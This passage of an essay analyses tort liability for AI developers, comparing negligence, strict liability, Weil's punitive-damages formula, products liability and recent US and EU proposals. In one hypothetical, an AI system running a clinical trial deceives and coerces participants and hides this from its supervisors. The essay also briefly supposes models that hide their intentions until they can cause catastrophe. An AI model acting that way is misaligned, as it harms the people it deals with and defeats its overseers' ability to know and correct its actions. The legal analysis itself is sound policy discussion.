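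Suppose the hospital's agent misreads an ambiguous test result and places the heart patient behind someone whose condition is slightly less urgent. Careful doctors make errors like this, and a well-tested agent presumably would too. The mistake doesn't suggest that the developer was careless, as putting the patient behind a routine knee operation would, so the family would have to name a missing precaution in the usual way. The doctrine therefore gives little help with subtle errors, where carelessness may be hardest to prove. Ramakrishnan concedes that victims of the most obvious malfunctions could probably find enough evidence without it, and mainly wants to spare them the expense.

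Making these cases easier to win might also lead lawyers to uncover less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan expects them to keep investigating, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring larger awards. The complaint in *Raine*, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

### The incentive not to investigate

Investigating a risk creates legal risk for a developer, because its own report can become evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that such records may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury. If the records show that the company knew about the danger and went ahead anyway, it may owe punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter.

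Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid testing. But regulators can order them to test, while AI developers face much weaker oversight. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because everyone else relies heavily on the developers to discover what their models might do.

A developer that wants to avoid leaving evidence could even favor a more dangerous kind of release. If it runs a model on its own servers, the logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numerical settings that anyone can then download and run), the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

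Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't reliably predict how an AI system will fail, partly because they expect it to understand the world as a person does. Developers could find out much more through testing, but they have the least incentive to do it. Rane's example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The car could not recognize jaywalking, a flaw that no pedestrian could have guessed but that the company could have tested for.

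Rane goes too far in claiming that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models might misbehave. OpenAI's answer to the *Raine* complaint cites a public safety scorecard for the model involved. But a company that publishes some results can still avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it, and has an incentive to do so.

The "should have known" standard only partly prevents developers from benefiting from ignorance. A developer that skipped a test any reasonable developer would have run can't use its ignorance as an excuse, but the plaintiff has to show what the test would have found. Ignorance may also protect the company from punitive damages, which usually require recklessness or worse. The standard is weakest for new dangers, which most need investigating, because a reasonable developer might not have known to look for them. One example is the unexpected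 effects of training on insecure code.

Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of its model's behavior, having independent testers try it on realistic uses, and letting outsiders check the data and code. It would also need a review before anyone used the model for a new purpose. A company that had avoided testing would have no evidence to rebut the presumptions.

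This is a sensible way to discourage ignorance, but the presumption against harmful uses is very broad. It would cover self-driving cars and the hospital's scheduling agent even if they were safer than the people they replaced. Rane also expects that a carmaker could reduce its responsibility by publishing data showing that its cars sometimes fail to avoid pedestrians. Under ordinary negligence rules, such data could make the carmaker's position worse by proving that it knew about the danger. A pedestrian who never saw the data would be no safer. Testing should count in a company's favor when it shows that the risk is low or leads the company to fix a problem, but it is hard to see why disclosure alone should.

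Legislators could go further and punish the failure to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to look for or disclose such harms, or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, executives who had failed to hire evaluators could be personally liable. But these penalties would apply only after someone had been hurt and won a lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

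Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce serious risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work. California and New York have taken a step in this direction by requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Mandatory testing addresses the incentive problem most directly, because developers can no longer gain by choosing not to look for risks. It would also give juries a clearer idea of what reasonable care requires. According to Choi, breaking a specific safety rule can itself establish a breach of duty, while following one is persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof.

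## Strict liability as an alternative to negligence

### Weil's case for strict liability

In the example of the $2 million test, negligence law leaves victims to bear the $1 million of expected harm that remains after reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that harm because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for strict liability for companies that train and deploy advanced AI systems. He starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The price a company charges for access to a model doesn't reflect the danger to strangers. If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would count that harm among its own costs when deciding what to release.

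Suppose the developer in the example expects a profit of $0.6 million after paying for the test. Under negligence, it keeps the profit and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it releases the model and leaves society $0.4 million worse off on average. Under strict liability, it has to pay for that harm and expects to lose $0.4 million, so it holds the model back.

Weil also expects strict liability to produce better safety research. Negligence mostly requires established precautions, so a developer has little legal reason to invent new ones. A strictly liable developer saves money with any method that reduces harm, and the government doesn't need to identify that method in advance. Sometimes the best precaution is to delay, and Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a company seeing a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait for better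 tools to understand its model.

Strict liability would also make causation easier to prove. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will be difficult when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This inference requires a negligent act, so it doesn't help people injured by a developer who took reasonable care.

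### Whether AI development is abnormally dangerous

The most direct route to strict liability in American law is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a blaster whose rubble hits a bystander and who has to pay despite taking reasonable precautions. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Under the Third Restatement, it must meet two conditions:

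- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

(The Second Restatement, which is older, treats common usage as one of six factors and not as an absolute bar.)

Weil thinks that training frontier models, the most capable ones, is clearly uncommon because so few companies can afford the computing power. But the Restatement's commentary treats distributing electricity as common even where a single company does it, since the wires run to nearly every building. A judge could reason the same way about a model that millions of people use. The outcome depends largely on how broadly the judge describes the activity, as it does with the foreseeability of harm. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers, which would weaken Weil's argument each year.

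The risk condition is also disputed. Weil believes that reasonable care may leave a highly significant risk of catastrophe, but concedes that courts have never treated a software project as abnormally dangerous and probably wouldn't if they applied existing law mechanically. Misuse is especially hard to fit into the test, because nobody would use a model to build a weapon if everyone involved took reasonable care. Similarly, courts have refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns.

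Even if a court accepted Weil's argument, the heart patient's family might not benefit. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If it applies to AI because a model might help start a pandemic or escape human control, harm from a bad surgical schedule is of a different kind. Legislators could avoid these difficulties by declaring AI development abnormally dangerous and stating which harms are covered.

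### Catastrophes too large to compensate

Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. A catastrophe that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer long before it finished compensating the victims' families, and after human extinction nobody could sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is split among the hundred participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive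 damages on top of the $100,000.

The proposal first appeared in a January 2024 draft, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper is now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027. Weil explained the original formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

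S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injury also halves that risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
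- EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries that the developer could compensate.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each plaintiff suffered one hundredth of the compensable harm. If all the injuries have the same connection to the catastrophic risk, EP / EA is 1 and S is $20 million.

The formula has to use expected harm because the near miss might never have happened. Suppose there was only a 10 percent chance that the trial would injure anyone. CT is then $1 million, and the total punitive award is $20 billion. Before deploying the system, the developer would have expected to pay a tenth of that, which equals the $2 billion risk it created. Weil's suggestion that juries could use the harm that actually occurred, on the assumption that the company will withdraw the system, would reduce the award to $2 billion and the developer's expected payment to $200 million,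 only a tenth of the risk. However, the correct award of $20 billion may be more than many companies can pay.

The other difficulty is estimating N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. Jurors would then hear from rival experts. Weil told Filan that the estimates could be rough as long as they weren't consistently too high or too low. That seems optimistic when experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and when a small change in a tiny probability can add billions to an award. Weil fairly points out that a regulator would have to make similar estimates, and make them before the model had failed.

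Current law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits make them wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger than the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement but would prefer legislation, partly because companies need to know their liability before they make decisions.

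Legislation could also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or showed that it had enough money of its own. This would give the insurer, a more cautious business, a say in the decision. But Weil told Filan that the largest policies now pay about $10 billion, while the original paper assumed that insurance might cover losses of up to $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low limit and let companies prove that they could insure more. Losses above the limit would count toward punitive damages.

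Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, because a company that expects no small accidents has little reason to worry about punitive damages. This could be a serious problem with a model that hides its intentions until it can do great harm. Companies might also find cheap ways to prevent small accidents that do little to prevent catastrophes. The formula doesn't fully solve this, because EP / EA only divides the total among plaintiffs. If every injury has an equally weak connection to the catastrophe, the ratio is still 1.

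Weil also accepts other limits. Companies can move abroad, governments can take over AI development, and foreign states may steal models that no private company could protect. Tort law also doesn't cover some harms, such as the danger created when one company's open release pushes its competitors to be less careful.

### Benefits, misuse and insolvency

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm they cause but couldn't charge for all the good they do. Suppose the release in the example also gives outsiders $3 million of benefits, perhaps because researchers build on it or patients get free medical advice. After adding the developer's $0.6 million profit and subtracting the $1 million of expected harm, the release is worth $2.6 million to society. A developer that would release the model under negligence would still hold it back under strict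 liability, because the $3 million goes to other people.

Weil answers that the government should pay for benefits to outsiders directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, any subsidy above $0.4 million would change the developer's decision. Weil adds that excusing developers from liability is a badly targeted subsidy. That is true here, because a negligence rule saves the developer the same $1 million whether outsiders gain $3 million or nothing.

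Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. Developers decide how a model should respond to countless kinds of request, such as a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the company has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. A general grant for AI development doesn't change this, since the company receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for giving useful answers would help, and no government is likely to administer one. This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but it is weaker for catastrophes, where the expected harm may be much larger than the external benefits of the capability that causes it.

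Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner can steal from a crypto wallet. In another example, a university carelessly modifies a developer's model and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Making the original developer pay in either case would seem strange if it had no reason to expect the harm. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its developer would struggle to insure against them all.

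A narrower rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that judges would have trouble identifying them. A model that can attack a power grid on its own may qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code should, because the same skill helps defenders repair their systems. To draw the line, a court would have to compare risks and benefits, as it already does in negligence cases. Weil is willing to accept liability for at least some misuse, and thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon.

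Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives companies worse incentives than negligence does when a disaster would bankrupt them. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The safer release carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable release carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then survive.

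Weil's punitive damages would partly solve this problem. The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. A company worth several hundred billion dollars could pay either amount after a near miss, so it would have a good reason to choose the safer release. But this again depends on near misses happening. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover much larger losses than they do now, because a policy that pays at most $10 billion costs the insurer the same in either disaster.

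### Foreseeability under strict liability

Foreseeability still matters under strict liability. The Restatement's test for an abnormally dangerous activity requires a foreseeable risk, although a developer that has warned of catastrophe would struggle to deny that it foresaw one. In Weil's formula for punitive damages, N is the expected harm that a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had, so a danger that nobody could have suspected would add nothing to the damages.

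Foreseeability matters even more in products liability, which makes sellers liable for defective products. Lawyers often call this liability strict, and it is for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. But a dangerous AI model usually has no manufacturing defect, so the plaintiff has to challenge the design or the warnings. In many states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Warnings likewise have to cover only risks the seller knew or should have known about. Ramakrishnan notes that these rules are very close to negligence.

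Some states also ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. This test is stricter, because a careful manufacturer can still sell a product that is less safe than consumers expect. But it doesn't make every injury evidence of a defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that properly warned consumers don't expect a product to be free of all risk. On that view, the hospital's agent is probably defective if it puts the heart patient behind a routine knee operation, but not necessarily if it misreads an ambiguous test.

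According to Ramakrishnan, Catherine Sharkey is probably the best-known supporter of products liability for AI. Sharkey developed the argument in a 2024 article on AI-powered medical devices. A traditional reason for holding manufacturers liable is that injured people can't see how a product was made, and that reason applies at least as well to AI. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product, but the judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI chatbot as one. Ramakrishnan worries that products liability applies only to things a company sells or distributes. If a developer uses a dangerous model internally or lets someone steal it, the victims would still need to sue for negligence.

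The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and doesn't require proof of fault. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

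But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released or while the manufacturer still controlled it, for example through updates. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the manufacturer's own ignorance does not establish the defense. Countries can restrict this defense for some products.

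This defense is narrower than the American argument that a harm was unforeseeable. The side effects of training on insecure code surprised experts, but researchers discovered them by asking the model ordinary questions. A victim could therefore argue that the defect had been discoverable. The manufacturer would reply that nobody knew to look for it, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

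The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs most negligence claims.

### Current proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for American states in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so plaintiffs wouldn't have to satisfy the Restatement's test. It would cover harm that reached any of these thresholds:

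- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The deaths and injuries could come from a single event or accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The heart patient's death would count if the same company's models caused 99 other deaths that year, even in unrelated accidents. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths without any event most people would call a catastrophe.

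The bill would apply only to developers that had trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. Hospitals and other deployers would be exempt from it but could still be liable under existing law. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design." This rule goes further than California's AB 316, under which defendants can still dispute foreseeability.

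For models with published weights, however, the bill makes developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from frontier models, so a court would have to decide which clause controls. If the foreseeability condition applies, a developer could argue that nobody foresaw what strangers would do with its model. A company running the same model on its own servers would not have this defense, even though it has more control.

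The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), has no catastrophe threshold and would also cover deployers and distributors. It would treat a model's output as part of the product "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person," so a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that a particular output was unforeseen. But the plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, and courts would consider whether the developer had tested for foreseeable failures and guarded against foreseeable misuse. The developer could therefore argue that its testing had been reasonable.

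Congress is considering a federal version of products liability, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a plaintiff who challenges a design generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks. This doesn't apply if the design is "manifestly unreasonable," which the bill doesn't define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Deployers would be liable for modifying or misusing a system, but according to the National Law Review, they could ask to be dismissed from the case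 if the developer was available and solvent.

| Proposal or law | Who is liable | For what | Whether surprise is a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability model bill | Developers of frontier models | Harm above the catastrophe thresholds | No, except perhaps for open-weight releases |
| Products liability model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from defective frontier models | No, but foreseeability helps to determine whether there is a defect |
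| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Harm from defective AI systems | Often, because most design and warning claims require a foreseeable risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | Injury and certain other losses from defective products | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect |

According to Ramakrishnan, Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability*, due to appear in the *California Law Review* in 2027, proposes products liability or strict liability for some harms from AI, negligence for others, and no liability for the rest. The objection about outside benefits supports a division like this. A hospital pays for a scheduling agent and receives much of its value, so the developer can raise the price to cover the cost of accidents. A company that gives free medical information to millions of people has no customer to charge, so strict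 liability would make it more likely to stop.
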